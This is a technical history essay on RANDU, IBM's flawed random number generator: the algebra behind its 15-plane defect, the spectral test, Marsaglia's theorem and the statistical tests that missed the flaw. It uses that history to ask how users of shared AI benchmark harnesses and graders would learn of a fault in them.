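# RANDU, the flawed random number generator, and what its history suggests for shared AI evaluation tools

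## Random number generators and AI scoring software as shared tools

RANDU was a random number generator that IBM distributed for its System/360 computers in the 1960s. Its outputs look random individually, but any three in a row satisfy a simple equation, so points plotted from successive triples lie on 15 parallel planes instead of filling a cube. Specialists had published work describing this defect in RANDU's family of generators by 1965, but RANDU stayed in programs, textbooks and compilers for decades.

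Finding the fault in RANDU was easier than getting the news to the people who ran the routine, which took much longer. AI laboratories now share evaluation software in much the same way. RANDU's history raises the question of how, and how soon, the users of this software would learn of a fault in it.

### Why simulations need random numbers

A Monte Carlo simulation estimates a quantity by averaging over many randomly drawn cases. *Random Number Generation and Testing* (1959), an IBM manual for computer users, gives the example of finding the volume of an irregular solid. The solid is enclosed in a cube of known volume C, and N points are scattered at random in the cube. If n of them land inside the solid, its volume is roughly (n/N) × C. For example, if 3,150 of 10,000 points in a one-litre cube land inside, the estimate is 0.315 litres. Each point uses three random numbers, one for each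 coordinate.

The Monte Carlo method came out of weapons research at Los Alamos. Metropolis (1987), in *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method*, recalls that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed reviving statistical sampling after seeing the speed of ENIAC, an early electronic computer. John von Neumann worked out the idea in a letter of March 1947, which Eckhardt (1987) describes as the first formulation of a Monte Carlo computation for an electronic machine. The letter outlines a program that follows neutrons through a ball of fissionable material. The program picks a neutron's position and velocity, where it first collides, and what happens in the collision. If the nucleus splits, the program picks the number of new neutrons and follows each of them. Enough of these histories give a statistical picture of the neutrons as a whole.

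Each of these decisions uses random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, which a formula converts into the physical quantity needed. For example, taking the negative natural logarithm of each number gives distances between collisions in the right proportions. Businesses soon used the same technique. IBM's manual mentions a job-shop simulation that used about 5,000 random numbers in a 15-minute run, as well as traffic simulations for designing highways and signals.

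Statisticians already had printed tables of random digits when the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, began in 1947 to make a table of a million digits by counting electronic pulses (L'Ecuyer, 2018, *History of uniform random number generation*). Its equipment punched one digit per second onto 20,000 cards. RAND explained that with the largest earlier table, its researchers would have had to reuse the same digits many times, which might have introduced unwanted correlations. But computers read cards slowly, and their memories were far too small to hold such a table.

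Engineers could instead have wired a source of physical noise into the machine. Von Neumann (1961), in *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits*, a talk first published in 1951, rejected this only because anyone who suspects an error in a calculation has to repeat some of it, and fresh random numbers on the second run would make the comparison useless. An arithmetic rule avoids this problem because it gives the same sequence every time it starts from the same number. It also needs almost no memory and runs fast. L'Ecuyer puts the speed of one such rule on ENIAC at 5,000 decimal digits per second.

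A pseudorandom number generator, or generator for short, is a fixed arithmetic rule whose outputs programs use as if they were random, though nothing about them is random. Von Neumann joked that anyone who considers arithmetical methods of producing random numbers is "in a state of sin".

### A generator worked by hand

Von Neumann's method was to square a number and take the middle digits as the next number. Taussky and Todd give an example starting from 2061 in *Generation and Testing of Pseudo-random Numbers*, their 1954 report for the US National Bureau of Standards. The square of 2061 is 04247721, so the next number is 2477, and the one after that is 1355. Such sequences tend to enter a short loop or collapse to zero. L'Ecuyer cites a trial in which the sequence reached zero after about 500,000 numbers.

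Derrick Lehmer, a number theorist, proposed something more predictable at a Harvard symposium in September 1949. Multiply the last number by a constant, divide the product by a second constant and keep the remainder:

xₙ₊₁ = a·xₙ mod m

Here "mod" means taking the remainder, a is the multiplier, m is the modulus, and the starting number is the seed. *Generating Uniform Random Numbers* (1980), part of Donald Knuth's standard textbook *The Art of Computer Programming*, gives the rule with an optional constant, which the program adds before it takes the remainder. Any generator of this form, with or without the constant, is a linear congruential generator. RANDU has no added constant.

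Park and Miller (1988), in *Random Number Generators*, illustrate the rule with a multiplier of 6, a modulus of 13 and a seed of 1. Six times 1 is 6. Six times 6 is 36, which leaves 10 after division by 13. Six times 10 is 60, which leaves 8, and six times 8 is 48, which leaves 9. Carried on, the rule gives

1, 6, 10, 8, 9, 2, 12, 7, 3, 5, 4, 11, 1, …

The sequence goes through every whole number from 1 to 12 once before it returns to 1 and repeats. The length of this cycle, here 12, is the generator's period. Dividing the outputs by 13 gives fractions between 0 and 1. The period depends on the multiplier. With 5 in place of 6, the sequence from seed 1 runs 1, 5, 12, 8 and then returns to 1, so it never reaches the other eight numbers.

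Lehmer's version for ENIAC used a multiplier of 23 and a modulus of 100,000,001, and its period of 5,882,352 was known in advance from number theory. He took the seed from a wastepaper basket of punched cards. He also suggested the prime 2³¹ − 1 as a modulus for binary machines. With a prime modulus m and a suitable multiplier, the generator produces every value from 1 to m − 1, as in the toy example.

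For years most programmers avoided a prime modulus because it required division, which was slow. A power of two made division unnecessary. In decimal notation, the remainder when 7,394 is divided by 100 is its last two digits, 94. A binary computer can find the remainder after division by a power of two in the same way, by keeping the lowest digits of the product and letting the rest overflow. Taussky and Todd describe a generator of this kind on a Bureau of Standards computer in 1950, which used the modulus 2⁴² and produced each number with one multiplication instruction. A set of 16,384 numbers gave satisfactory results in a series of statistical tests.

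By 1959 IBM's manual was recommending a power-of-two modulus as "easier, faster, and for most purposes just as good" as Lehmer's prime. It added that a multiplier with few 1s in binary saves more time, because shifts and additions can replace the multiplication. RANDU follows this advice closely, with a modulus of 2³¹ and a multiplier of 65,539, or 2¹⁶ + 3, which has only three 1s in binary. Park and Miller conclude that both were chosen for ease of computation.

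Programmers knew that the shortcut had drawbacks. A generator with a power-of-two modulus and no added constant has a period of at most a quarter of the modulus, about 537 million for RANDU. Its last binary digit never changes, and the digits near it repeat after a few steps. Taussky and Todd did not consider this a problem because their calculations usually needed only the leading digits, and IBM advised users who wanted random bits to take them from there. Using the leading digits does not fix the defect that made RANDU notorious, which is the relationship between successive numbers.

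### Even spread and independence

Von Neumann required that each digit in a random sequence appear with probability one-tenth and that consecutive digits be independent of each other "in all combinations". For a generator with outputs between 0 and 1, the equivalent requirements are that individual outputs spread evenly over the interval and that earlier outputs not help predict later ones.

A linear congruential generator with a full period meets the first demand almost automatically. The toy example is perfectly even, with each number appearing once per cycle, but it fails the second demand completely. Adding any number in the sequence to twice the next one always gives 13 or 26. For example, 1 and 6 give 13, 6 and 10 give 26, and 10 and 8 give 26. On a graph, the twelve pairs therefore lie on two straight lines.

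This is hard to see in the list of numbers. Park and Miller compare the list with the sequence for a multiplier of 7, which runs 1, 7, 10, 5, 9, 11, 12, 6, 3, 8, 4, 2. They expect most people to find this sequence less random because 12, 6, 3 and 8, 4, 2 in its second half proceed by halving. But 7 is 13 minus 6, and the points for a multiplier of 7 are the mirror image of the points for 6. The ties between neighbouring numbers are equally strong in both sequences, but some are easier to see in the sequence for 7.

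The toy example exaggerates the problem, because twelve points could never fill a square. With a modulus in the billions, the lines (or planes, for triples) can lie so close together that they have no noticeable effect on many simulations. The multiplier determines how close together they are. In the volume calculation, a generator whose triples fall on a few widely spaced planes leaves slabs of the cube that no point enters, and the size of the error depends on how the solid lies across those slabs. This can happen even when the individual outputs are evenly distributed.

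Independence is also the harder property to check. To test single outputs, a programmer can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into ten equal parts and count how many numbers land in each. Testing pairs of successive outputs this way takes 100 cells, triples take 1,000, and sets of six take a million, with no natural length at which to stop. Von Neumann considered it impractical to test random numbers exhaustively, and reported that people found it "more trouble to test them than to manufacture them".

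According to L'Ecuyer, from about 1950 to 1967 mathematicians who studied how a generator's successive outputs relate mainly computed the linear correlation between outputs a fixed distance apart. This correlation can be close to zero even when the outputs depend strongly on each other in another way.

### From a question to a score

One ready-made tool in AI evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, including "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. How many minutes does the journey take?" The benchmark's file stores this question with its reference answer, 95.

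The scoring harness is the software that gives a model the tasks, collects the answers and computes the score. It puts the question about the train into a standard prompt, perhaps with an instruction on how to format the answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls each attempt at a task a trial and the complete record of it a transcript. Its testers run several trials of a task because a model's replies vary from run to run.

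Suppose the reply is that the journey takes 1 hour and 35 minutes. The grader is the part of the harness that marks this answer right or wrong. A grader that matches text searches for "95", does not find it and marks the reply wrong. This is one of several ways a harness can fail to credit a correct answer. The benchmark's makers might instead have used a language model as the grader, called a model judge. It receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and would probably accept 1 hour and 35 minutes as equivalent to 95 minutes. For a task that asks for a computer program, the grader would usually run the program against a set of tests.

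The harness records a 1 or a 0 for each reply. If 410 of the 500 replies pass, the score is 82%. Research papers and product announcements usually report only that percentage, so readers cannot tell how the harness scored the reply to the question about the train.

### Many users, few inspectors

IBM said it published its 1959 manual because business and industry increasingly needed random numbers, while papers on random sampling appeared in journals and textbooks that reached only a small share of computer users. IBM also warned in the manual that choosing a good multiplier required some understanding of the mathematics. A packaged routine spares its users that work because someone else has already chosen the multiplier.

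A laboratory that downloads a benchmark and its harness is in a similar position. Other people wrote the prompts, the reference answers and the grader. The laboratory also has a reason not to change them, because if it alters the grader, it can no longer compare its score directly with everyone else's.

Written guidance on using these tools is recent. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments on a draft until the end of March 2026 and observed that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how evaluators should build their own evaluations or interpret the results.

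A flaw in a private random number generator affects one programmer's results, but a flaw in a shared one affects every user's results in the same way. Two groups that both relied on RANDU could therefore agree and both be wrong. Repeating the calculation would not reveal the flaw. Von Neumann wanted repeatable sequences so that a second run could expose a machine error, but a second run from the same seed also reproduces any flaw in the generator. Similarly, a text-matching grader that wrongly rejects "1 hour and 35 minutes" will reject it every time the laboratory submits it. To find the fault, someone has to compare the tool's output with something independent of it, such as a different generator or an answer marked by hand.

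A shared error also does not reliably cancel out when users only want to compare results. The grader in the example deducts marks from models that write durations in hours and minutes but not from those that use minutes alone, so it can change which model ranks higher. RANDU's effect also depended on the calculation, which could come out well if it used the outputs one at a time but go badly wrong if it used them in threes.

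## 1963 to 1968: the defect and how it was found

### The equation linking three outputs

RANDU multiplies the last number by 65,539 and keeps the remainder after division by 2³¹, or 2,147,483,648. Young (2013), in *Randu*, a note for a university physics course, derives the link between successive outputs in a few lines. Two steps of the generator multiply a number by 65,539 twice, so the derivation starts from the square of the multiplier:

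65,539² = (2¹⁶ + 3)² = 2³² + 6·2¹⁶ + 9

The first term, 2³², is exactly twice the modulus, so it leaves no remainder and drops out. Since 2¹⁶ is 65,539 − 3, the other two terms equal 6·65,539 − 9. Two steps of RANDU therefore give six times the result of one step, minus nine times the starting number:

xₙ₊₂ = 6xₙ₊₁ − 9xₙ mod 2³¹

From a seed of 1, RANDU produces 65,539, then 393,225, then 1,769,499. The equation gives the same second and third numbers, since 6 × 65,539 − 9 × 1 is 393,225 and 6 × 393,225 − 9 × 65,539 is 1,769,499. Taking the remainder first changes the result at the ninth output, where the equation gives 3,869,854,947 and subtracting 2³¹ leaves 1,722,371,299.

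Programs divide the outputs by 2³¹ to get fractions between 0 and 1. If u, v and w are three successive fractions, the equation becomes

9u − 6v + w = a whole number

Young lists triples (u, v, w) from a run with the seed 314159. For the first, (0.58781, 0.52555, 0.86299), 9u − 6v + w comes to 3. For the next, (0.44801, 0.92114, 0.49477), it comes to −1.

Each fraction lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the sum is more than −6 and less than 10. Because it is also a whole number, it can take only the 15 values from −5 to 9. Each value defines a plane through the cube, and the planes are parallel because the coefficients 9, −6 and 1 never change. The distance between neighbouring planes is 1/√(9² + 6² + 1²), or about 0.092. RANDU goes through about 537 million triples before it repeats, and all of them lie on these planes, with an average of about 36 million on each.

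The equation also makes the next number easy to predict, even from rounded values. The first two numbers in Young's run round to 0.59 and 0.53. Calculating 6 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.59 gives −2.13, and adding 3 to bring the result between 0 and 1 gives a prediction of 0.87. The actual third number is 0.863. A prediction made from numbers rounded to two decimals is never off by more than 0.075, if 0 and 1 count as the same point.

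### Where 65,539 came from

IBM's 1959 manual does not mention RANDU or its multiplier, 65,539, but the multiplier has few 1s in binary and also meets the manual's two other recommendations for binary machines. The manual recommends a multiplier that is 3 above or below a multiple of 8, which gives the longest possible period, and close to 2 raised to half the word length. The System/360 had 32-bit words, so half the word length is 16, and 65,539 is 2¹⁶ + 3, which is close to 2¹⁶ and 3 above a multiple of 8.

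Shifts and additions can replace multiplication by 65,539, because 65,539x equals 65,536x + 2x + x, and the first two terms are x shifted left by 16 bits and by one bit. Even the ordinary multiply instruction on the IBM 709 and 7090 generally ran faster when the multiplier had fewer 1s in binary.

*Random Numbers in Scientific Computing* (2010), an introduction for researchers, gives a slightly different reason for choosing 65,539, saying that it sped up the modulo operation on 32-bit machines. But the power-of-two modulus already makes that operation fast, whatever the multiplier. In Young's version of the routine, the program only has to add 2³¹ when overflow leaves a negative result, since the first bit of the word holds the sign.

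IBM chose a multiplier near half the word length to make neighbouring numbers independent. If a programmer divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 65,536 equal parts, knowing which part contains one output doesn't help predict which part contains the next, because multiplying by more than 65,536 stretches each part over at least the whole interval. IBM wanted the same to hold when the sequence runs backwards, and knew no easy way to find suitable multipliers much above the square root of the modulus.

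This argument covers pairs and leaves out triples. A multiplier that is a power of two plus a small number d has the square

(2ʰ + d)² = 2²ʰ + 2d(2ʰ + d) − d²

If the multiplier is 2ʰ + d and 2²ʰ is a multiple of the modulus, every output is 2d times the previous one minus d² times the one before that, up to a multiple of the modulus. With d = 3, this is RANDU's equation. The two recommendations therefore work badly together, because a multiplier near the square root of the modulus with very few 1s in binary tends to be a power of two plus a small number.

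IBM's illustration for binary machines has the same weakness in an extreme form. It uses a four-bit word, a seed of 9 and a multiplier of 5, which is 2² + 1. The sequence runs 9, 13, 1, 5 and back to 9. Each number is the previous one plus 4, minus 16 when the sum overflows. IBM meant the example only to show the steps of the procedure, but with d = 1 the outputs would also rise in equal steps on a full-sized word.

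### Slices of empty space

Researchers first noticed the defect in RANNO, a routine at Yale that followed the same pattern as RANDU and was written for a 36-bit computer. In 1963 Martin Greenberger and a fellow researcher, Lach, looked at its output on an oscilloscope and saw "slices of empty space" where points should have been.

The longer word does not remove the problem. A 36-bit machine uses one bit for the sign, so its natural modulus is 2³⁵. A multiplier of 2¹⁸ + 3 then gives RANDU's equation, because 2³⁶ is a multiple of 2³⁵. The coefficients are still 9, −6 and 1, so the points still fall on 15 planes, with more points on each plane because the modulus is larger.

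Greenberger described the problem in *Method in Randomness*, a three-page note in the March 1965 *Communications of the ACM*. He had already written a text on random number generation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and IBM's 1959 manual lists it among its references.

People could see the gaps on the oscilloscope without knowing the equation. Young suggests a way to find them by counting. A program divides the cube into N small cells, generates triples and marks each cell that a triple lands in. After M triples, the marked share should average 1 − e^(−M/N) if the numbers are independent. That is 63% when M equals N and more than 99% when M is five times N. With RANDU, some cells stay empty however long the program runs.

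MacLaren and Marsaglia reported in the *Journal of the ACM* in 1965 that several commonly used generators had passed the usual tests for randomness but then given poor results in Monte Carlo work. They therefore proposed stricter tests and tried them on the common generators and on two new methods. They thought the main difficulty was that certain simple functions of several successive numbers did not have the distribution that probability theory predicts.

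For RANDU, 9u − 6v + w is such a function. With independent numbers it would vary continuously between −6 and 10, but with RANDU it takes only 15 values. A tester who happened to tabulate it would have seen the fault within a few dozen triples. Knowing which function to try was harder, and the routine tests of the time checked other properties.

### The spectral test

Coveyou and Macpherson (1967) published a method that removes this guesswork in *Fourier analysis of uniform random number generators*. They had circulated it as a report in 1965, before the paper appeared in the *Journal of the ACM* in January 1967. The method, now known as the spectral test, calculates the largest gap between parallel hyperplanes that contain all of a generator's points. A hyperplane generalizes a line in two dimensions, or a plane in three, to any number of dimensions.

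The word "Fourier" in the title refers to breaking a pattern down into waves. One such wave through the cube has its crests on the planes where 9u − 6v + w is a whole number. RANDU's points all lie on these crests, so their contributions add up to full strength, whereas independent random points would fall on crests and troughs alike and their contributions would roughly cancel. The wavelength is the gap between planes, and the spectral test finds the longest wave of this kind.

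In practice this is a search for small whole numbers. For triples, the test looks for coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃, not all zero, for which c₁ + c₂a + c₃a² is a multiple of the modulus, where a is the multiplier. Each set that qualifies gives planes at a distance of

1/√(c₁² + c₂² + c₃²)

so the smallest set gives the widest gap. (For a modulus that is a power of two the condition needs a small adjustment, because the generator never produces even numbers from an odd seed.) The test uses only the multiplier and the modulus, and its result holds for the generator's full period. A tester does not have to generate a single random number.

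In the generator with multiplier 6 and modulus 13, for example, every pair of successive outputs (x, y) satisfies x + 2y = 13 or x + 2y = 26, so the pairs lie on two lines. After dividing the outputs by 13, the distance between the lines is 1/√(1² + 2²) = 1/√5, or about 0.45.

RANDU does well on pairs. The smallest coefficients are 16,387 and 16,383, which put the lines about 0.00004 apart, too close together to matter in almost any simulation. IBM's reasoning about neighbouring numbers was sound for pairs. For triples, the coefficients fall to 9, −6 and 1, and the gap between planes is more than 2,000 times as wide.

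Knuth later called the spectral test by far the most powerful test known. In *The Spectral Test*, a section of *The Art of Computer Programming*, he wrote that all good linear congruential generators pass it and all those then known to be bad fail it.

### Marsaglia's theorem

The spectral test examines one generator at a time, but Marsaglia (1968) gave a four-step proof that applies to all generators that multiply and keep the remainder. It appeared in *Random Numbers Fall Mainly in the Planes*, a six-page note from Boeing's research laboratories. For any such generator with modulus m, the points formed from n successive outputs lie on fewer than (n!·m)^(1/n) parallel hyperplanes, whatever the multiplier, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

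1. Take whole numbers c₁, c₂, …, cₙ for which c₁ + c₂a + … + cₙaⁿ⁻¹ is a multiple of m. Each output is a times the last one, less some multiple of m. So if c₁ multiplies one output, c₂ the next and so on, the total is also a multiple of m. Dividing by m turns the outputs into fractions and the total into a whole number.
2. Every point made of n successive fractions therefore lies on one of the hyperplanes c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ = 0, ±1, ±2 and so on.
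3. At most |c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₙ| of these hyperplanes pass through the cube, because the fractions are between 0 and 1.
4. For every multiplier and modulus, there is a set of coefficients, not all zero, whose absolute values add up to no more than (n!·m)^(1/n).

For RANDU, the coefficients 9, −6 and 1 meet the condition in the first step, because 9 − 6 × 65,539 + 65,539² equals 2³², which is twice the modulus. Their absolute values add up to 16, one more than the 15 planes RANDU's points actually fall on.

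For the fourth step, the difficult one, Marsaglia relied on a theorem of Hermann Minkowski. For triples, each set of coefficients is a point in space. The sets that meet the condition form a regular grid containing one in every m whole-number points. The sets whose absolute values add up to at most R fill an octahedron around the origin, with a volume of 4R³/3. Minkowski proved that a solid without dents, symmetric about the origin, must contain a grid point other than the origin once its volume reaches eight times the volume per grid point. The volume per grid point here is m, so the octahedron must contain such a point when 4R³/3 = 8m, or R³ = 6m. For a modulus of 2³¹, R is about 2,344.

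Marsaglia illustrated the result with a 32-bit modulus, for which the limit is 2,953 planes. Such a generator can produce 357,913,941 separate triples. Covering that many independent random points would take about a hundred million planes, because a plane can generally pass through only three of them. He compared the points' regularity to "the atoms in a perfect crystal at absolute zero".

He acknowledged that these generators worked surprisingly well for many problems, and that scores of papers had reported favourably on their periods and statistical properties. But he worried that the regularity might have produced "bad, but unrecognized, results" for 20 years. He based this suspicion on geometry, and his 1968 note contains no example of such a result.

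### What RANDU shares with other generators

Marsaglia wrote that no change of seed, multiplier or modulus could remove the defect. This is true of the lattice structure, the regular arrangement of the points, but the 15 planes come from RANDU's multiplier, so a different multiplier could avoid them.

*Regularities in Congruential Random Number Generators* (Marsaglia, 1969) extended the result to generators with an added constant and helps explain the difference. A lattice repeats one small block, its unit cell, throughout the space. Marsaglia proved that if the outputs are left as whole numbers, the unit cell for points of n successive outputs has a volume of at least mⁿ⁻¹. For random whole numbers, the volume would almost certainly be 1. The multiplier cannot bring the volume below mⁿ⁻¹, but it affects the cell's shape. A good multiplier gives a compact cell, with roughly equal spacing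 in every direction. RANDU's points are crowded together within each plane, with wide gaps between the planes.

*Random Numbers in Scientific Computing* calls the multiplier 16,807 with the modulus 2³¹ − 1 an acceptable choice. Triples from this generator satisfy 90u − 44v + 631w = a whole number, so they lie on 764 planes about 0.0016 apart. RANDU's planes are nearly 60 times as far apart with almost the same modulus, which shows how much the choice of multiplier matters.

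The advantage of a good multiplier shrinks when a simulation uses more numbers for each case. RANDU's equation still holds for any three neighbours in a longer run of outputs, so its points never need more than 15 hyperplanes. Meanwhile the limit for every generator with its modulus falls quickly:

| Successive outputs per point | Limit for any multiplier, modulus 2³¹ | RANDU |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 | 2,344 | 15 |
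| 4 | 476 | at most 15 |
| 6 | 107 | at most 15 |
| 10 | 38 | at most 15 |

RANDU is far worse than the best generator of its size for calculations that use three numbers at a time, but not dramatically worse for those that use ten.

Specialists have drawn different conclusions from this. Marsaglia considered all congruential generators unsuitable for general Monte Carlo work. *Random Numbers in Scientific Computing* also advises against ever using one for numerical simulations, even though it lists an acceptable multiplier. Young, who was teaching students to recognise a bad generator, reports reasonable results from RANDU after changing its multiplier from 65,539 to 16,807. The disagreement is mostly about which calculations to plan for. Someone who knows that a program uses its numbers three at a time can choose a multiplier that makes the gaps negligible. Marsaglia's objection is strongest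 for general-purpose routines, because their suppliers can't know how users will group the numbers.

Other mathematicians soon took up the comparison with crystals. *The lattice structure of multiplicative congruential pseudo-random vectors* (Beyer, Roof and Williamson, 1971) includes worked examples in two to six dimensions and cites work on X-ray crystallography.

### Which generators the warnings named

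RANDU appears in the 1967 manual for Version II of IBM's Scientific Subroutine Package, a library of routines for the System/360. Greenberger's note, MacLaren and Marsaglia's paper, and the report on the spectral test had all come out about two years earlier. The package had an earlier version, so RANDU may have first been released less than two years after these warnings.

Greenberger's warning was about RANNO. To apply it to RANDU, a reader had to know RANDU's multiplier and notice that it was also a power of two plus 3. The algebra from there takes one line. MacLaren and Marsaglia refer in their abstract only to "several of the commonly used procedures", which gave programmers a reason to distrust the usual tests but did not tell them which routine to remove.

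Marsaglia published his note in 1968, after the manual, and did not name RANDU either. He gave limits on the number of planes for six moduli, including 2³² and 2³⁵ but not RANDU's modulus, 2³¹. A RANDU user who calculated the limit for 2³¹ would have got 2,344 planes, the most any multiplier could achieve with that modulus. To learn that RANDU had only 15, the user would have had to find the coefficients 9, −6 and 1.

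March 1965 is therefore a reasonable date for when the defect became known, if "known" means that specialists had published it for a generator of the same design. Neither Greenberger's note nor Marsaglia's warned programmers about RANDU by name.

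## Why routine tests passed RANDU

Learmonth and Lewis (1973), in *Statistical Tests of Some Widely Used and Recently Proposed Uniform Random Number Generators*, mention several reports of tests for even spread, runs and pairs, "all confirming RANDU's adequacy". The reports may well have been accurate, because those tests examine outputs one at a time, two at a time, or as a pattern of rises and falls, and RANDU's defect hardly shows in any of these.

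### Two outputs compared with three

Two successive RANDU outputs determine the third, but one output alone gives practically no help in predicting either of the next two. If u, v and w are three successive outputs, then w is 6v − 9u with the whole-number part removed. To someone who knows only u, w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, because 6v passes through six complete units as v goes from 0 to 1. The same is true for someone who knows only v, because 9u passes through nine complete units as u goes from 0 to 1.

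The gaps calculated by the spectral test reflect this contrast: about 0.00004 between the lines for pairs, but 0.092 between the planes for triples.

### What each test measures

In 1938, Kendall and Babington-Smith proposed the frequency, serial and gap tests for tables of random digits, according to L'Ecuyer. Testers later applied the same ideas to generators.

The frequency test counts how many single outputs land in each of a set of equal cells, and adds up

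(observed − expected)² / expected

over all the cells. This total is the chi-square statistic. For random numbers it is usually close to the number of cells minus one. A much larger total means that the outputs favour some cells, and a much smaller one means that they are suspiciously even. RANDU has no favourites: over a full period it produces two out of every eight consecutive whole numbers, once each.

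The serial test on pairs divides a square into equal cells and counts how many pairs of successive outputs fall in each. It catches generators with a small multiplier, for example, because a very small output is always followed by another small one. RANDU's pairs lie on parallel lines, but with 32 divisions per side, about a thousand of these lines cross every cell, so the gaps between them have no visible effect on the counts.

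The gap test counts how many outputs fall between visits to one part of the interval. If that part is the lowest tenth, a random sequence returns to it immediately with probability 0.1, after one other output with probability 0.9 × 0.1, and so on. Different proportions mean that the visits cluster or are too regular. A gap of one output involves three successive numbers, u, v and w, but the test records only whether each lies in the chosen part, which discards most of the information in RANDU's equation. If the chosen part is the lower half, the test discards all of that information. As v ranges over either half, the 6v term in the equation covers exactly three whole units, so w falls in each half equally often. Longer gaps involve four or more outputs and may carry a faint trace of the defect.

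A run is a stretch in which every number is higher than the one before, or every number is lower. In 200,000 random numbers, about 41,700 upward runs have one step, 18,300 have two and 5,300 have three. A generator that drifts slowly produces too many long runs, and one that zigzags produces too many short ones. In a random sequence, two successive steps both go up with probability 1/6, both go down with probability 1/6, and change direction with probability 2/3. RANDU's equation, applied to evenly spread pairs, gives exactly the same probabilities. RANDU therefore produces the expected total number of runs, and only the mix of lengths, which depends on four or more outputs, can differ from that of a random sequence.

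The correlation test multiplies each output by the one a fixed number of steps later (the lag) and averages the products. The average is close to 1/4 if the outputs are independent, and higher if large outputs tend to be paired with other large ones. Each product involves only two outputs, so RANDU's average is also close to 1/4. Adding more lags does not help much, because each lag still compares only two outputs. *A comparison of the correlational behavior of random number generators* tested lags up to 50 and did find evidence of nonrandomness in generators with a prime modulus.

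### A comparison of 193 generators in Texas

C. E. Gates of Texas A&M University believed that the generators then in use were good only for "piddling around in the classroom". To find out whether RANDU was fit for research, Speed and Laurito tested 193 linear congruential generators at Texas A&I University (*The Generation of Random Numbers on the IBM 360/44*, 1971). They used frequency, pair, gap and correlation tests, along with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between the actual and expected shares of outputs below any given value. None of the five tests checked triples of outputs.

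The pair test was demanding, and only 68 of the 193 generators passed. A multiplier of 5, for example, gave a chi-square total of about 56,000 where random numbers would average 1,023. RANDU passed from all three of its starting values. Its frequency results varied more:

| Starting value | Frequency test | Pair test |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 | 1,140.5 | 1,003.7 |
| DCBABEB (hexadecimal) | 1,073.9 | 1,071.5 |
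| 1111111111 | 930.5 | 1,001.5 |

RANDU failed the frequency test twice because two of its totals fell outside the range Speed and Laurito accepted, 948.1 to 1,097.9. They concluded that the choice of starting value was critical. But about one in ten truly random samples also falls outside this range, and one of the failing samples was too uneven while the other was too even. A longer sample from the starting value 3 passed.

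They also concluded that RANDU seemed adequate for up to 100,000 numbers but not beyond. From the hexadecimal starting value it had passed every test, but it failed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after generating 120,000 numbers. Their table gives that result a probability of 0.31, which means 31% of truly random samples would deviate at least as much. They were right to distrust RANDU, but these results are not good evidence against it. Its actual defect is present from the first three outputs, whatever the seed.

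Their recommended replacement is more revealing. It had a multiplier of 2⁹ + 1, or 513, an added constant of 1 and the same modulus as RANDU. It passed every test, and they judged it the best of the 193. But any five successive numbers from this generator satisfy

xₙ₊₄ − 4xₙ₊₃ + 6xₙ₊₂ − 4xₙ₊₁ + xₙ = 2²⁷ mod 2³¹

For example, the first five values starting from 0 are 0; 1; 514; 263,683; and 135,269,380. The left side is then 135,269,380 − 4 × 263,683 + 6 × 514 − 4 × 1 + 0, which is 134,217,728, or 2²⁷. Points formed from five successive outputs therefore lie on at most 16 hyperplanes, about 0.12 apart, which is wider than the gap between RANDU's planes. The replacement is much better than RANDU for triples, but it has the same kind of fault in five dimensions, which none of the five tests covered.

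### Adding a test on triples

At the Naval Postgraduate School in California, Learmonth and Lewis compared RANDU with five other generators. They drew 100 samples of about 65,500 numbers from each and applied a runs test and serial tests on pairs and triples. For each test, they compared the spread of each generator's 100 results with that of every other generator's.

In the runs test, RANDU's results differed from those of the other five generators, but not clearly. The probability of such a difference arising by chance was between 0.4% and 5.4%, depending on the generator compared. The researchers already suspected a second generator, but its results blended in with those of the good ones. They concluded that the runs test had virtually no ability to separate good generators from bad, and hoped that they had "laid it to rest forever".

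RANDU produced nothing startling in the pair test, which divided each side of the square into 16. The generator with multiplier 16,807 and modulus 2³¹ − 1 did stand out, though it is far better than RANDU for triples. Learmonth and Lewis suspected that the somewhat wider spacing between its lines was the cause. That explanation is doubtful, because the lines are only about 0.00006 apart and the test's cells were 0.0625 wide.

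The test on triples divided the cube into 4,096 cells, for which random numbers give an average chi-square total of 4,095. The other five generators came within two standard deviations of this figure, but RANDU averaged 28,787 and failed in all 100 samples.

RANDU's equation accounts for this number almost exactly. If u and v each lie in a known sixteenth of the interval, 6v − 9u can vary by at most 6/16 + 9/16, or 15/16. The third output can therefore reach only 15 of the 16 possible cells, and it reaches some of them more often than others. Adding up the differences from an even spread gives an expected total of about 28,800.

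L'Ecuyer credits Good with working out the serial test for any number of dimensions in 1953, and MacLaren and Marsaglia had seen generators of RANDU's type fail in three dimensions by 1965. The main obstacle to running the test was storage. Learmonth and Lewis needed 4,096 memory cells to hold the counts, and doubling the number of divisions per side would have taken eight times as many. That much storage was inconvenient but possible on the computers of the day, so the methods of the time were good enough to catch RANDU.

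### The power of a test

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a given defect when the defect is present. A test can have high power against one defect and almost none against another. Even knowing that a test examines triples is not enough for a user to predict whether RANDU would fail it.

Deley's online tutorial *How Computers Generate Random Numbers* introduces the triples test with an ordinary die, which has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible results for three throws. RANDU would fill these 216 cells evenly. As the second value, v, moves across any sixth of the interval, 6v passes through one complete unit, so the third throw is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6. A tester who checked triples only on this grid would have missed the flaw.

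For the actual test, Deley used a die with 30 sides, which gives 27,000 cells. Once the first two throws are known, 6v − 9u can vary by only 15/30. That rules out half of the possible third throws, so 13,500 cells always stay empty. In ten trials of 270,000 triples each, RANDU's chi-square total was between 452,000 and 456,000, compared with about 27,000 for random numbers. In the same tutorial, tests on single outputs and pairs found nothing blatantly wrong with RANDU.

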